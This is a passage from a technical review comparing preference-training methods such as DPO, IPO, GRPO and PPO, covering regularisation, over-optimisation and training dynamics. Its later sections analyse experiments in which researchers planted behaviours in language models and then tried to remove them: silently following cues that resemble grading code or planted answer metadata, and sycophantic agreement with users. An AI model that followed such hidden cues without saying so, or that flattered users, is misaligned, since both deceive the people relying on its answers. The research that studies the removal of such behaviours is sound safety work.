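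Their experiments on a 2.8-billion-parameter model come close to separating the two factors. They ran iterative DPO for three rounds, with new answers in each, and took the labels from either an explicit preference model or the model's own implicit preferences. They also devised DP3O, which keeps the original pairs fixed but mixes their labels with the explicit model's estimates of how likely people are to prefer each response. The table shows the average of the win rates against the SFT model's answers and against the chosen responses in the dataset.

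| | No separate preference model | Explicit preference model |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed pairs** | 63.3% (DPO) | 68.0% (DP3O) |
| **New answers each round** | 66.8% (iterative DPO) | 72.7% (iterative DPO) |

Using new answers instead of fixed pairs added 3.5 points without an explicit preference model and 4.7 points with one. Using the explicit preference model added 4.7 points on fixed pairs and 5.9 on new answers. Both changes therefore seem to matter, the preference model slightly more.

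Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025), argue that online methods benefit from a separate judge because judging an answer is often easier than writing one. A good judge can then be a fairly simple function, which takes fewer preference pairs to learn. Reinforcement learning only has to find a model that scores well with this judge, whereas DPO has to learn to write good answers directly from the pairs. Shi and colleagues' theorem about rewards that depend on only a few features describes a similar advantage.

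The explanations make different predictions about what happens when DPO gets fresh answers but no better judge:

- If outdated answers are the main problem, most of the gain should remain. In Song and colleagues' version, fresh answers help even without labels.
- If the missing explicit preference model is the main problem, most of the gain should disappear.
- If online training works because judging is easier than writing, the gain should also disappear, because a model that judges by its own probabilities is no simpler than the model that writes. Even a separate judge should then help little on tasks where judging is as hard as writing.

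In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, iterative DPO with an explicit preference model scored 9.4 points higher than DPO. Without the explicit model, the gain was 3.5 points, or 37% of the full gain, so neither the preference model nor the fresh answers can explain all of it.

The exact split is uncertain because the experiment used a small model, with one β and one learning rate for all DPO runs. The paper's main text says the learning rate was the same in all experiments, but its appendix gives the explicit preference model a rate ten times that of the DPO runs. The explicit model may therefore have been the better judge partly because its learning rate suited it better.

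Training on fresh answers can do harm when the judge labelling them is unreliable. When Zhang and colleagues flipped 30% of the preference labels, iterative DPO still had a higher win rate than ordinary DPO, 54% to 49%. When they flipped 45%, its win rate fell to 11%, compared with 38% for ordinary DPO. The damage grew with each round, presumably because each round trained on the judge's new mistakes.

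The judge may be the easier part when the aim is to remove an unwanted behaviour. If a program can detect the behaviour reliably, it can label fresh answers accurately, as in the Meta team's mathematics experiments.

### Whether online DPO is still DPO

Defenders of the DPO loss can point out that DPO works when trained on answers freshly sampled from the model. A critic can reply that DPO trained this way is just reinforcement learning.

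Researchers classify online DPO in different ways. Song and colleagues use "hybrid" for methods that add online labels to offline pairs, and exclude these methods from their analysis. Tang and colleagues treat online and offline training as two uses of the same loss. Lanchantin and colleagues describe even ordinary DPO as an offline reinforcement learning method. The Google benchmark ran DPO online and listed it with PPO and GRPO as one of many RLHF algorithms.

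The mathematics gives the critic some support. Suppose the current model has written one right and one wrong answer to a prompt. For this group of two, GRPO's advantages are +1 and −1. Leaving aside clipping, the KL term and any correction for length, GRPO changes the model in the direction

∇ log π(right) − ∇ log π(wrong)

Online DPO moves it in the same direction, multiplied by β · w. As the margin grows, the gradient weight w limits drift from the reference model, roughly as GRPO's KL term does. The methods differ more with many answers per prompt, because GRPO uses all of them and DPO normally uses two. They can also reach different end points, as in the case Shi and colleagues constructed, where online DPO falls short of RLHF.

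How to describe a failure that online DPO fixes depends on what "DPO" means. If DPO is a loss function, the failure was a data problem. If DPO is the whole procedure that Rafailov and colleagues proposed, with no sampling during training and no reward model, the failure is a limit of DPO, because no choice of β or learning rate supplies newly sampled answers. People who disagree about whether DPO is structurally limited may therefore agree about every experimental result.

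Online DPO also gives up much of the simplicity that made DPO popular. It needs a judge throughout training, and in most of their runs Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 GPUs to train the model and another 8 to generate and score answers. It is still lighter than PPO, and a sampler updated only every 100 steps can generate the answers for all those steps in parallel.

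## What regularisation strength and training length can change

A developer who can't collect new answers can still retrain on the same pairs with a different β or learning rate, or with more updates. The new settings must let the model change enough to lose the unwanted behaviour, but not so much that the rest of its behaviour gets worse. In theory β prevents the model from changing too much, but on typical preference data it can't do so alone.

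### Why β does not restrain the model by itself

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, showed that β has less effect the closer raters are to unanimity. Perfect training at β = 1 multiplies the odds of the chosen response by 4 if 80% of raters prefer it, by 99 if 99% do, and by infinity if they all do. At β = 2 the multipliers are the square roots of these, and the last is still infinite. When raters are unanimous, the best possible DPO model therefore gives the rejected response zero probability at every β.

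This can happen even when raters disagree, because a pair with only one vote always looks unanimous. With three votes per pair, a response that 80% of people prefer still wins all three about half the time.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues confirmed the argument on a toy model with three answers and one comparison per pair, in which A beat B, B beat C and A beat C. DPO moved towards always giving answer A over 18,000 updates at every β they tried.

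"A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences" argues that RLHF overfits less than DPO because its reward model never learns the infinite reward differences that unanimous votes imply. If the learned difference is 3, for example, the optimal model at β = 1 multiplies the reference model's odds of the preferred response over the rejected one by about 20. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this accidental limit. Stopping training early can limit the model instead, and every DPO run in effect does so, because no real run reaches the optimum at which the rejected response has zero probability. How far the model moves from the reference therefore depends on the learning rate and the number of updates as well as on β.

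IPO, the variant that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed, gives β its role back. Its loss is

(margin − 1/(2β))²

so training aims for a margin of 0.5 at β = 1, 5 at β = 0.1 and 50 at β = 0.01, and pushes the model back if it overshoots. In the toy experiment, IPO stayed close to the reference model when β was large. However, as *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out, IPO controls only the ratio between the two responses, so it doesn't rule out likelihood displacement.

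### A loss near zero with the behaviour unchanged

The probability of a rejected response always reaches zero eventually, but training may take too long for this to be a practical way to remove a behaviour.

Suppose a model gives an unwanted answer with a probability near 1 and the correct answer with a probability of e⁻²⁰, or about two in a billion. The margin has to exceed 20 nats (units of natural logarithm) before the correct answer becomes more likely than the unwanted one. At a margin of 10, the model still gives the unwanted answer 99.995% of the time. The table shows how the loss changes as the margin grows.

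| β | Loss at a margin of 10 | Gradient weight at a margin of 20 | Margin when the loss is 0.05 | Unwanted answer at that loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00005 | 0.000000002 | 3.0 | over 99.99999% |
| 0.5 | 0.007 | 0.00005 | 5.9 | 99.9999% |
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 29.7 | 0.006% |
| 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 59.4 | almost 0% |

At β = 1, the loss is nearly zero while the behaviour is intact. At β = 0.1, a loss of 0.05 requires a margin of about 30, more than enough to reverse the behaviour. This assumes that probability moves only between the two answers. With displacement, some of the probability could move to a third answer.

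Longer training can only partly make up for a high β. In plain gradient descent, each update widens the margin roughly in proportion to the learning rate times β times the gradient weight. Reaching a margin of 20 therefore takes about 105 times as many updates at β = 0.5 as at β = 0.1, and about 580,000 times as many at β = 1. Raising the learning rate tenfold has roughly the same effect as making ten times as many updates. At β = 0.5, raising the learning rate tenfold and training ten times as long would still fall just short of the margin reached at β = 0.1. Once a pair has saturated, doubling the training adds only about 0.7/β to the margin.

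Adaptive optimisers, which most developers use, reduce this effect by enlarging small gradients. But a saturated pair still influences an update much less than an unsaturated pair does.

Wang (2026), in *Group Orthogonalized Policy Optimization*, also describes a training signal that decays exponentially as the model becomes more confident, and attributes this to the KL divergence. The logistic function σ in the DPO loss is a more likely cause, because IPO also starts from an objective with a KL penalty and its squared loss doesn't saturate. IPO would still fail in this example at the usual β of 0.1, where its target margin is only 5. A target above 20 requires a β below 0.025.

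### When β is too low to help

Lowering β may not always improve removal, despite the pattern in the table, because β also multiplies the gradient. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) finds that at a fixed learning rate the model hardly moves when β is very small, moves furthest at an intermediate value, and moves less again as β grows. Movement peaks when β is about 4.6 times τ, the tolerance below which optimisation effectively stops.

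We can reproduce that figure by assuming that training ends when β times the gradient weight falls below τ. The weight starts at 0.5, so at τ = 0.01 a model with β below 0.02 does not train at all. The final margin is 28 at β = 0.046, 22 at β = 0.1, 8 at β = 0.5 and 4.6 at β = 1. In the example with a starting gap of 20, only values of β between about 0.027 and 0.12 would reverse the behaviour, so a sweep over 0.01, 0.5 and 1 would miss that range and make the failure look structural. Adaptive optimisers largely cancel the scaling of the gradient by β, so the lower end of the range should matter less when they are used.

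The same paper shows that runs with nearly identical loss curves can produce models that differ substantially in behaviour and in distance from the reference model. It proposes a modified loss that has the same optimum but in which β no longer directly scales the updates.

The double role of β may also explain why researchers disagree about what it does. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) treats a larger β as stronger pressure from the preferences, which matches its effect in the first updates but is the reverse of its role in the derivation of DPO. The paper also reports that two training paths ending at the same β produced models with measurably different capabilities. If this holds more widely, a sweep that keeps β constant within each run misses some possible outcomes.

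The arithmetic implies that lowering β should help remove a strong habit, but only down to a point, and that longer training should help most when β is already low.

### What low β does to a model's output

The results for low β are discouraging in the most direct comparison with reinforcement learning. In *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization*, Stylianou, Martinez Nuevo and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen2.5 models to adjust the sound of a loudspeaker. When a user asks for a warmer sound, for example, the model must reply with a pair of coordinates in a strict format. The researchers used about 90,000 user judgements to map how much people like each setting. They used this map to rank the answers in each pair for DPO and to calculate the reward for GRPO, where malformed answers received −1. The table shows how often the models used the correct format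 on requests of a kind they hadn't seen in training.

| β | DPO, 0.5B model | DPO, 1.5B model | GRPO, 0.5B model | GRPO, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 47% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 81% | 69% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 98% | 10% | 94% | 100% |

Stylianou and colleagues conclude that a low β lets DPO drift into malformed answers, whereas GRPO penalises such answers as soon as the model generates them. This is plausible, since the drift would be a case of likelihood displacement.

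However, DPO has no gradient at β = 0, so training shouldn't change the model. Unless the code treats zero as a special case, the 0% scores in the β = 0 row belong to the starting models. DPO at β = 0.1 would then have partly taught the smaller model the format instead of breaking it. The starting models used the format 54% and 100% of the time with a longer, expert-written prompt, but those scores don't show whether they would score 0% in this test.

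The larger model's results are also erratic, since it did much worse at β = 1 than at 0.5. The team kept the learning rate for DPO at 5 × 10⁻⁶, five times the default in the original DPO paper, so the sweep doesn't show whether a low β would be safe at a lower rate.

Another experiment suggests that β was not the main cause. The team trained five versions of the 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO first, then with DPO at β = 1 on pairs built mostly from the GRPO model's own answers. After DPO, four versions still used the format 100% of the time and the fifth used it 78% of the time, compared with only 10% for DPO alone at the same β. A better starting point and better-matched pairs made more difference than any change of β in the table. GRPO's results also depended on its settings. With two answers per prompt instead of eight or more, the smaller model used the format only 81% of the time.

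A collapse at low β in a much larger model is easier to interpret. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that Llama 3.3 70B, trained with DPO at β = 0.05, ended its answers by counting upwards or repeating itself. Raising β to 0.2 solved the problem. The collapse occurred in only one of the paper's set-ups, and the others worked at 0.05. All of them used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, 20 times the original default, so lowering it might also have worked. Raising β makes unwanted answers harder to remove. In the worked example, a run at β = 0.2 that stops at a loss of 0.05 reaches a margin of only 15, which is too small to remove the unwanted answer.

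An informal experiment, reported only in an online discussion, comes closer to changing a strong habit. A researcher tried to teach a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to talk like a pirate, using pairs in which a smaller model had written the chosen response in pirate speech and the rejected one in normal English. Ordinary DPO didn't work, so the researcher tried training for longer at a higher learning rate, switching to DPO-Positive, and changing β. Lowering β worked best, and the model then talked like a pirate some of the time. But it also got worse at ordinary chat and mathematics, and sometimes produced only repeated symbols.

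This is weak evidence because the researcher gave no scores or exact settings, but it fits the worked example, since a normal model would almost never answer in pirate speech and the margin would have to grow a lot.

Low β and long training don't always cause damage. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) tried 16 combinations of β, learning rate and number of updates on a model that handles customer-service tasks. One combination improved results in airlines, retail and banking, the three areas for which the paper gives detailed scores. Another overfitted, and the banking score fell to 0.01. A third made the model forget how to do airline and retail tasks.

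At least one setting therefore did no harm, but the improvement was modest. In retail, for example, the share of tasks in which the model took all the right actions rose from 41% to 46%. Part of that gain may be luck, because the team compared the 16 combinations on the same benchmark it used for the final scores.

### Quality peaks early

Too much training can do subtler damage than breaking a model's output. In over-optimisation, the model's answers get worse while the quantity being optimised keeps improving. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) measured this for DPO, IPO and a third loss, SLiC, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of β, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with human-written ones.

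For all three losses, the win rate first rose and then fell as the models moved further from the reference model. The runs with low β typically peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data, or about 180 updates, and then their win rate dropped as the KL divergence kept growing. IPO was less prone to this decline than DPO, as its fixed target would suggest, and the largest model was less prone to it than the smallest.

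These runs used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, half the original default, so the low rates that made DPO popular don't prevent over-optimisation. Rafailov and colleagues tried only that rate, and they tested on 256 prompts, so each win rate is uncertain by about 6 points. But the same pattern appeared across losses and model sizes, and it appeared again when DPO and SLiC were used with a different model on dialogue data.

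For DPO, neither the training loss nor the accuracy at ranking pairs had a clear relationship with the win rate, so the loss couldn't be used to find the win rate's peak. The win rate at first improved as the probability of the chosen responses fell, and declined only when that probability fell further, so a falling probability wasn't a simple warning sign either.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute over-optimisation in DPO to the same problem that Song and colleagues identified: fitting the preference pairs leaves the probability of other answers largely uncontrolled. In a small artificial task with a single preference pair, all three losses moved probability to sequences that appeared nowhere in the data. The trends were similar at β = 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, so changing β did not stop this.

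Reinforcement learning over-optimises too. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a fixed "gold" reward model stand in for human raters and trained a second reward model on its judgements. Optimising too hard against the second model lowered the gold score. The curve they fitted to their reinforcement learning runs also describes Rafailov and colleagues' DPO results well:

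quality = d · (a − b · log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence

The constants a and b depend on the model and the data. A simple quadratic in d fits the DPO results about as well, so the exact shape isn't certain. The similarity still shows that switching from DPO to reinforcement learning won't remove the problem if the reward is learned from limited data. GRPO had an advantage in the audio experiment because a program could detect every malformed answer.

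Later experiments have mostly confirmed the early peak. In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025), several DPO-like methods produced their best summaries after 30 to 40% of the data and then got worse. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* describes training Llama 3 8B Instruct on summarisation for four passes. By the second pass, a judge preferred the DPO model's summaries to the original model's well under half the time.

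These results qualify the prediction that longer training should help. More updates move the model further, but on these tasks the extra movement soon makes its answers worse. None of the experiments tracked a particular unwanted behaviour, so they don't show whether one would disappear before or after answer quality peaks.

### Replacing the KL penalty

If a weak penalty causes over-optimisation, a stronger one might allow longer training. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, ask whether the fixed pairs simply contain too little information or whether DPO makes poor use of them. They argue for the second explanation. Their method, χPO, changes one line of DPO and uses the same pairs. It replaces log(π/π_ref) in the loss with

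log(π/π_ref) + π/π_ref

The extra term in χPO has little effect when an answer's probability stays close to its value under the reference model, but becomes very large when the answer becomes much more likely. Huang and colleagues prove that χPO competes with any model whose answers the data cover well. They also prove that adding an SFT term to DPO doesn't give the same guarantee for realistic language models. However, adding an SFT term did stop refusals from falling in experiments by Razin and colleagues.

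The guarantee offers little help when a habit is firmly established. Huang and colleagues measure coverage by averaging π/π_ref over the trained model's answers, and a smaller number means better coverage. In the worked example, a model that gave the correct answer half the time would have a coverage number of about 120 million, though its KL divergence from the reference model would be only 9.3. χPO is designed to avoid such models. At β = 0.1, its push towards the correct answer would fall below 1% of its initial strength by the time that answer had become 100 times as likely, with a probability of about two in ten million. A penalty that prevents over-optimisation can therefore also preserve the unwanted habit. Using SFT first to raise the correct answer's probability would reduce this conflict, because χPO would then start from a better reference model.

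Tests by other teams support χPO as a remedy for over-optimisation, though not necessarily the best one. In the experiments with importance sampling, which weights pairs by how likely the current model is to write them, χPO was the only earlier method that didn't over-optimise at β = 0.01. SquaredPO, the loss proposed in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, held up better than χPO over four passes and beat DPO by a statistically significant margin after two or more. Since the pairs were the same, these results suggest that over-optimisation is partly a fault of the DPO loss. But Huang and colleagues acknowledge that fresh answers can also reduce it, so it isn't purely a structural limit either.

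### Whether a harmless setting exists

The amount a model must change to lose the behaviour doesn't by itself rule out a harmless setting. In the worked example, giving the correct answer 99% of the time requires a KL divergence of about 20 on the affected prompts. If one prompt in a hundred triggers the behaviour and the model stays the same on the rest, the average across all prompts is about 0.2. For comparison, the DPO models that Song and colleagues trained to summarise posts had a KL divergence of 69.

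The harm comes from unintended changes, either on other prompts or in answers that no pair covers. The learning rate, β and the number of updates mostly control how much the model changes. They have much less influence on which answers gain or lose probability, which depends on the pairs, the starting model and the loss. This would explain why the audio models kept their format when trained from a different starting point on different pairs, while changing β alone gave unreliable results.

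The tool-calling experiment and the sweeps by Mahadik and colleagues show that good settings exist for modest improvements. For a strong habit, the evidence suggests a trade-off between reversing the habit and avoiding damage to the model. Reversal may require a low β, but in the one experiment here where a low β began to reverse the habit, the model was also damaged. That experiment was too informal to show that the trade-off is unavoidable, and the sweep on planted behaviours varied β and the number of passes but not the learning rate.

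A better test would vary β and the learning rate together, save the model every few dozen updates, and measure how often each saved version shows the unwanted behaviour and how well it does on unrelated tasks. If any version loses the behaviour and keeps its abilities, the failure was a tuning problem. If the model always loses abilities before it loses the behaviour, the next thing to change is the preference pairs, because more tuning would still leave a model with one problem or the other.

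## Removing a deliberately planted behaviour

Researchers can test whether a training method removes a behaviour by planting the behaviour first. They fine-tune a model until it reliably misbehaves, apply the method, and count how often the model still misbehaves. In the 2026 technical report that took this approach, models kept following a planted cue after DPO. The report's results are the most direct evidence that DPO's failures are structural, but they are unreviewed, and the researchers say the work is ongoing and the results may change.

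### Three cues and five methods

The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the prompts contained a cue pointing to one answer. The cue was a snippet of Python that looked like part of a grading program, a block of metadata listing the "correct" answer, or the opinion of an invented authority. After three passes of SFT on such prompts, three models with 3 to 20 billion parameters chose the cued answer 98.5 to 100% of the time and almost never mentioned the cue.

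The researchers then tried to undo this with SFT, DPO, GRPO, PPO and SDFT, a kind of self-distillation in which the model acts as its own teacher. The prompts still contained the cues, but the labels now gave the right answers. The table shows how much each method reduced the rate at which the model chose the cued answer, in percentage points.

| Model | Cue | SFT | DPO | GRPO | PPO | SDFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
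| Qwen3-4B | grading code | 62.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | metadata | 73.6 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | authority | 70.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | grading code | 93.3 | 2.5 | 53.1 | 49.7 | 70.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | metadata | 87.8 | 0.6 | 57.2 | 75.4 | 22.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | authority | 94.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | grading code | 89.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.5 | – |
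| GPT-OSS-20B | metadata | 87.5 | 68.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | – |
| GPT-OSS-20B | authority | 90.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | – |

SFT worked in every condition, lowering the rate of the planted behaviour by 83 points on average. DPO lowered it by less than 4 points in eight of the nine conditions. The researchers attribute DPO's small effect to saturation.

### What the DPO sweep rules out

To check whether bad tuning was to blame, the researchers ran DPO with β at 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 and 1, each with 2, 5 and 10 passes over the data. The 36 runs covered the grading code and the metadata on Llama 3.2 3B, and the grading code on Qwen3-4B. DPO reduced the planted behaviour by 0.6 points in one run and not at all in the other 35. The researchers concluded that the failure is structural.

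Saturation can explain the failures at β = 1, where the loss is close to zero long before a strong habit reverses, but not those at β = 0.01. At the lower value, the gradient weight stays above 0.01 until the margin reaches about 460 nats. If the planted answer were still more likely at that point, the model must have initially favoured it by more than e⁴⁶⁰ to one, which is stronger than any realistic preference for one letter over another.

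Something else must therefore have gone wrong at β = 0.01. The model may have hardly changed, because the learning rate was too low or the small β shrank the updates. Or, if the chosen and rejected responses contained explanations as well as letters, DPO could have widened the margin by changing the wording of the explanations while leaving the choice of letter almost untouched.

The final loss of each run would help separate these possibilities. At β = 0.01, a loss of 0.69 means the model has hardly changed. A loss of 0.6 corresponds to a margin of about 20 nats, and a loss of 0.05 to about 300.

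The sweep didn't vary the learning rate, so it leaves the first possibility open. The only run with any effect used the lowest β and the most passes in the grid, so the sweep should have included even lower β and more passes. It also skipped the two conditions in which DPO had done best, the metadata cue on Qwen3-4B and on GPT-OSS-20B.

Different preference pairs might also have helped. The paper suggests that DPO did badly partly because its training pairs never included the model's own cue-following answers. Online DPO alone wouldn't solve this, since it can't form pairs when the model follows the cue every time. A more promising test would take the rejected response from the model and the chosen one from an outside source. If DPO then removed the behaviour, the earlier failure would have been a data problem.

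### The runs with 20 billion parameters

DPO's one success was on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, where it cut how often the model chose answers cued by metadata from 99% to 31%. If this was ordinary DPO, a limit built into the loss can't fully explain its failures elsewhere. The researchers suspect that model size plays a part, but DPO barely changed the same model's behaviour on the other two cues.

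The 20B experiments may not have used standard DPO. Their reported loss falls from 1.59 to −7.70, whereas the standard DPO loss starts at 0.693 and can't be negative. A reference model that was not a copy of the model in training could explain the starting value but not the negative ones, so either the code minimised a different loss or the curve shows some other quantity. Until the researchers clear this up, the success and the two failures at 20B are weak evidence about the standard loss. The sweep of smaller models doesn't have this problem because it ran on separate infrastructure.

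The 20B runs also hardly tested the removal of a planted behaviour. Before any planting, GPT-OSS-20B already chose the cued answer 91.5% of the time when the cue was the grading code, 88.5% when it was the metadata and 98% when it was the authority. Planting raised these rates by only 2 to 10.5 points. SFT then reduced the rate to about 10%, so it taught the model to ignore cues that it had followed before planting. Removing a habit that nobody planted is closer to what developers need, but the experiment was designed to measure the removal of a planted one.

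When the researchers gave the one successful DPO model another round of DPO on new questions, its rate rose from 31% to 90.5%, close to its original 88.5%. They describe this as a reversal of the clean-up.

### A planted habit that DPO did remove

An independent researcher's blog series contains a counterexample to the claim that DPO can't remove planted behaviours. *I Trained an AI to Be Sycophantic* used SFT on 3,236 examples to make Qwen3-8B flatter users and agree with their mistakes, then applied DPO with honest answers as the chosen responses and flattering ones as the rejected. In later posts, the researcher tried other methods on the same sycophantic model. The table's last column shows how often the model gave up a correct answer when a user challenged it.

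| Training | Overall sycophancy | Correct answers given up |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 25.6% | 25.9% |
| After planting | 46.7% | 60.0% |
| DPO | 26.8% | 26.4% |
| SimPO | 17.6% | 10.4% |
| IPO | 28.1% | 25.7% |
| GRPO | 16.9% | 8.2% |

DPO removed 94% of the increase in overall sycophancy. It also saturated, with a final loss of 0.007 and β times the margin at about 7, but by then most of the planted behaviour was gone. The habit's initial strength explains the difference from the multiple-choice experiment. If a model gives up a correct answer 60% of the time and defends it 40%, a margin of about 0.4 nats is enough to make defending it the more likely response. Saturation stops DPO from removing a habit only if the habit starts out so strong that the loss gets close to zero before the habit is gone.

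The evidence is limited because it comes from one model and an unreviewed blog, and some questions appeared in both training and testing. DPO also did not fully remove the sycophancy. After DPO, the model agreed with wrong suggestions 44.7% of the time, compared with 39.3% for the original model. After 5 further updates on flattering examples, it was more sycophantic by one measure than the original model was after 50 such updates.

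*The Best Fix Left the Faintest Trace* describes the several attempts behind the GRPO result. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, a common default for GRPO, nothing changed over 576 updates. At 10⁻⁵ the model partly recovered, and 2 × 10⁻⁵ gave the result in the table. The first attempt therefore failed because of a tuning problem, like some failures of DPO. GRPO's low sycophancy came with lower accuracy. Without pressure from a user, the model answered 53.1% of factual questions correctly, against 57.7% after DPO and 61.6% for the original model. The ranking is not a fair comparison of the losses, because GRPO had four attempts and the post on DPO describes only one.

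### Why reinforcement learning sometimes did nothing

In the multiple-choice experiment, GRPO and PPO removed between 0 and 98 points, depending on the model, the cue and the random seed. The averages in the table obscure this variation. On Llama 3.2 3B with the grading code, GRPO removed 82 points with one seed, 77 with another and none with a third, so the average of 53 does not match the result of any single run. According to the training logs, every answer in every failed run received an advantage of zero.

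These were zero-variance groups, whose equal rewards leave GRPO nothing to learn from. Their frequency follows from a short calculation. Suppose the model follows the cue with probability p each time it answers, and every other answer is right. A group of G answers all follow the cue with probability p^G, and none do with probability (1−p)^G. The chance of a mixed group, from which GRPO can learn, is therefore

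1 − p^G − (1−p)^G

With p = 0.99 and G = 8, the chance is 1 − 0.923 − 0.000, or about 8%. The table gives it for other values.

| Share of answers that follow the cue | Groups of 4 | Groups of 8 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 75% | 94% | almost 100% |
| 90% | 34% | 57% | 99.9% |
| 99% | 3.9% | 7.7% | 47% |
| 99.9% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 6.2% |
| 99.9999% | 0.0004% | 0.0008% | 0.006% |

If a behaviour appears 99% of the time, GRPO should still get some mixed groups to learn from, where some responses show the behaviour and others don't. The logs contain no mixed groups, which suggests that the planted models omitted the behaviour much less than 1% of the time. A measured rate of 100% isn't precise enough to show this.

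Rare right answers could also explain why the seeds differed so sharply. If one answer in 10,000 is right and each run samples 10,000 answers, about 37% of runs will sample no right answer. In the rest, the first success makes the next one slightly more likely, and learning can accelerate. This would produce a mixture of complete failures and large successes, much like the one on Llama.

Before training, the researchers checked for variety by sampling 8 answers to each of 30 prompts. At ordinary temperatures, every sample followed the cue. This was true of both the Llama model with seed 42, on which GRPO later succeeded, and the one with seed 456, on which it failed. The test was too small to predict the outcome, because if 0.5% of a model's answers were right, a set of 240 samples would contain no right answers 30% of the time.

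The formula applies less directly to PPO, because PPO with a value model compares each answer with the value model's prediction rather than with the rest of a group. But PPO has a related problem, because penalising an answer changes the model's scores in proportion to 1 minus the answer's probability. A penalty therefore has almost no effect on an answer that the model is nearly certain to give.

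More varied sampling, with 8 answers per prompt and a temperature of 1.5, let GRPO remove the metadata behaviour completely and PPO remove 96.6% of it, so the failure in that case was a tuning problem. No high-temperature setting worked on the grading code.

When the group was doubled to 16 answers, training again removed none of the metadata behaviour. An unlucky run is a more likely explanation than the researchers' suggestion that the extra answers dilute the gradient. When right answers are rare, the chance that a group contains one grows in proportion to the group size, G. A single right answer has an advantage of √(G−1), which GRPO then averages over G answers. The expected push therefore grows with √(G−1), and is about 46% larger with 16 answers than with 8. Repeating the run with other seeds would test whether the result was bad luck.

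Zero-variance groups are also common when no behaviour has been planted. *EP-GRPO* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed a standard GRPO run on mathematics problems with groups of 8. The reward didn't vary in 59% of 16,882 training steps, and the share rose from 54% early in training to 62% late. The 59% includes groups in which every answer was right, so not all of these steps were missed chances to correct the model.

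Too much SFT can make the problem worse. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter coding model with SFT for between 1 and 5.8 passes, then ran the same GRPO training on each version. Before GRPO, more SFT raised the model's success rate on a single attempt from 15% to 19%. After GRPO, the order reversed. At its peak, the version with the least SFT solved 81% of problems at least once in ten attempts, while the version with the most solved 48%.

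Aphale and Liu blame a loss of variety. For rewards of 1 and 0, the average variance within a group is

p(1−p)(G−1)/G

where p is now the chance of a right answer. With groups of 8, more than half of the groups are entirely wrong once p falls below 8.3%. The version with the most SFT started above that level but fell below it during GRPO, reaching 2% in one run. Neither a KL penalty nor label smoothing, which discourages overconfident predictions during SFT, rescued it. A 6.7-billion-parameter model whose success rate started at 35% or more had no such trouble.

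Planting a behaviour means training a model with SFT until it answers almost every prompt the same way. A behaviour that appears 100% of the time is close to the worst case for on-policy reinforcement learning.

### The same kind of cue, planted less deeply

He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, planted similar cues but stopped training when the cues triggered the behaviour about 70% of the time. Jiang's website hosts the earlier multiple-choice report, so this is a follow-up, not an independent replication. Its comparison leaves out DPO, but it does test whether reinforcement learning works better when the planted behaviour is less consistent.

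The team took questions that a model answered correctly without a cue and measured how often it switched to the planted wrong answer when the cue was present. They also tested PEARL, their own version of GRPO. PEARL samples some answers from the prompt as usual and starts others partway through a saved answer that follows the cue, which trains the model to recover from a bad start.

| | GPT-OSS-20B: switched | GPT-OSS-20B: accuracy without cue | Qwen3-4B: switched | Qwen3-4B: accuracy without cue |
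|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before planting | 26.1% | 57.5% | 19.8% | 53.8% |
| After planting | 70.3% | 45.5% | 71.9% | 46.8% |
| SFT | 5.9% | 57.2% | 3.9% | 47.4% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 56.1% | 74.8% | 25.1% |
| One pass of SFT, then GRPO | 7.2% | 56.0% | 1.3% | 40.8% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 58.7% | 1.6% | 49.7% |

On GPT-OSS-20B, GRPO roughly matched SFT, although it had removed almost nothing from the same model in the earlier experiment. This fits the idea that certainty was the obstacle, but the two experiments differ in other ways. Here, the model switched to the cued answer on only 26% of questions before planting. In the earlier tests it chose the cued answer about 90% of the time, so the questions, prompts or scoring clearly matter.

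On Qwen3-4B, GRPO failed without a pass of SFT first. He et al. say that SFT helped because it gave GRPO some normal answers to compare. A model that follows the cue 72% of the time on average can still produce no mixed groups, if it always follows the cue on most questions and never on the rest.

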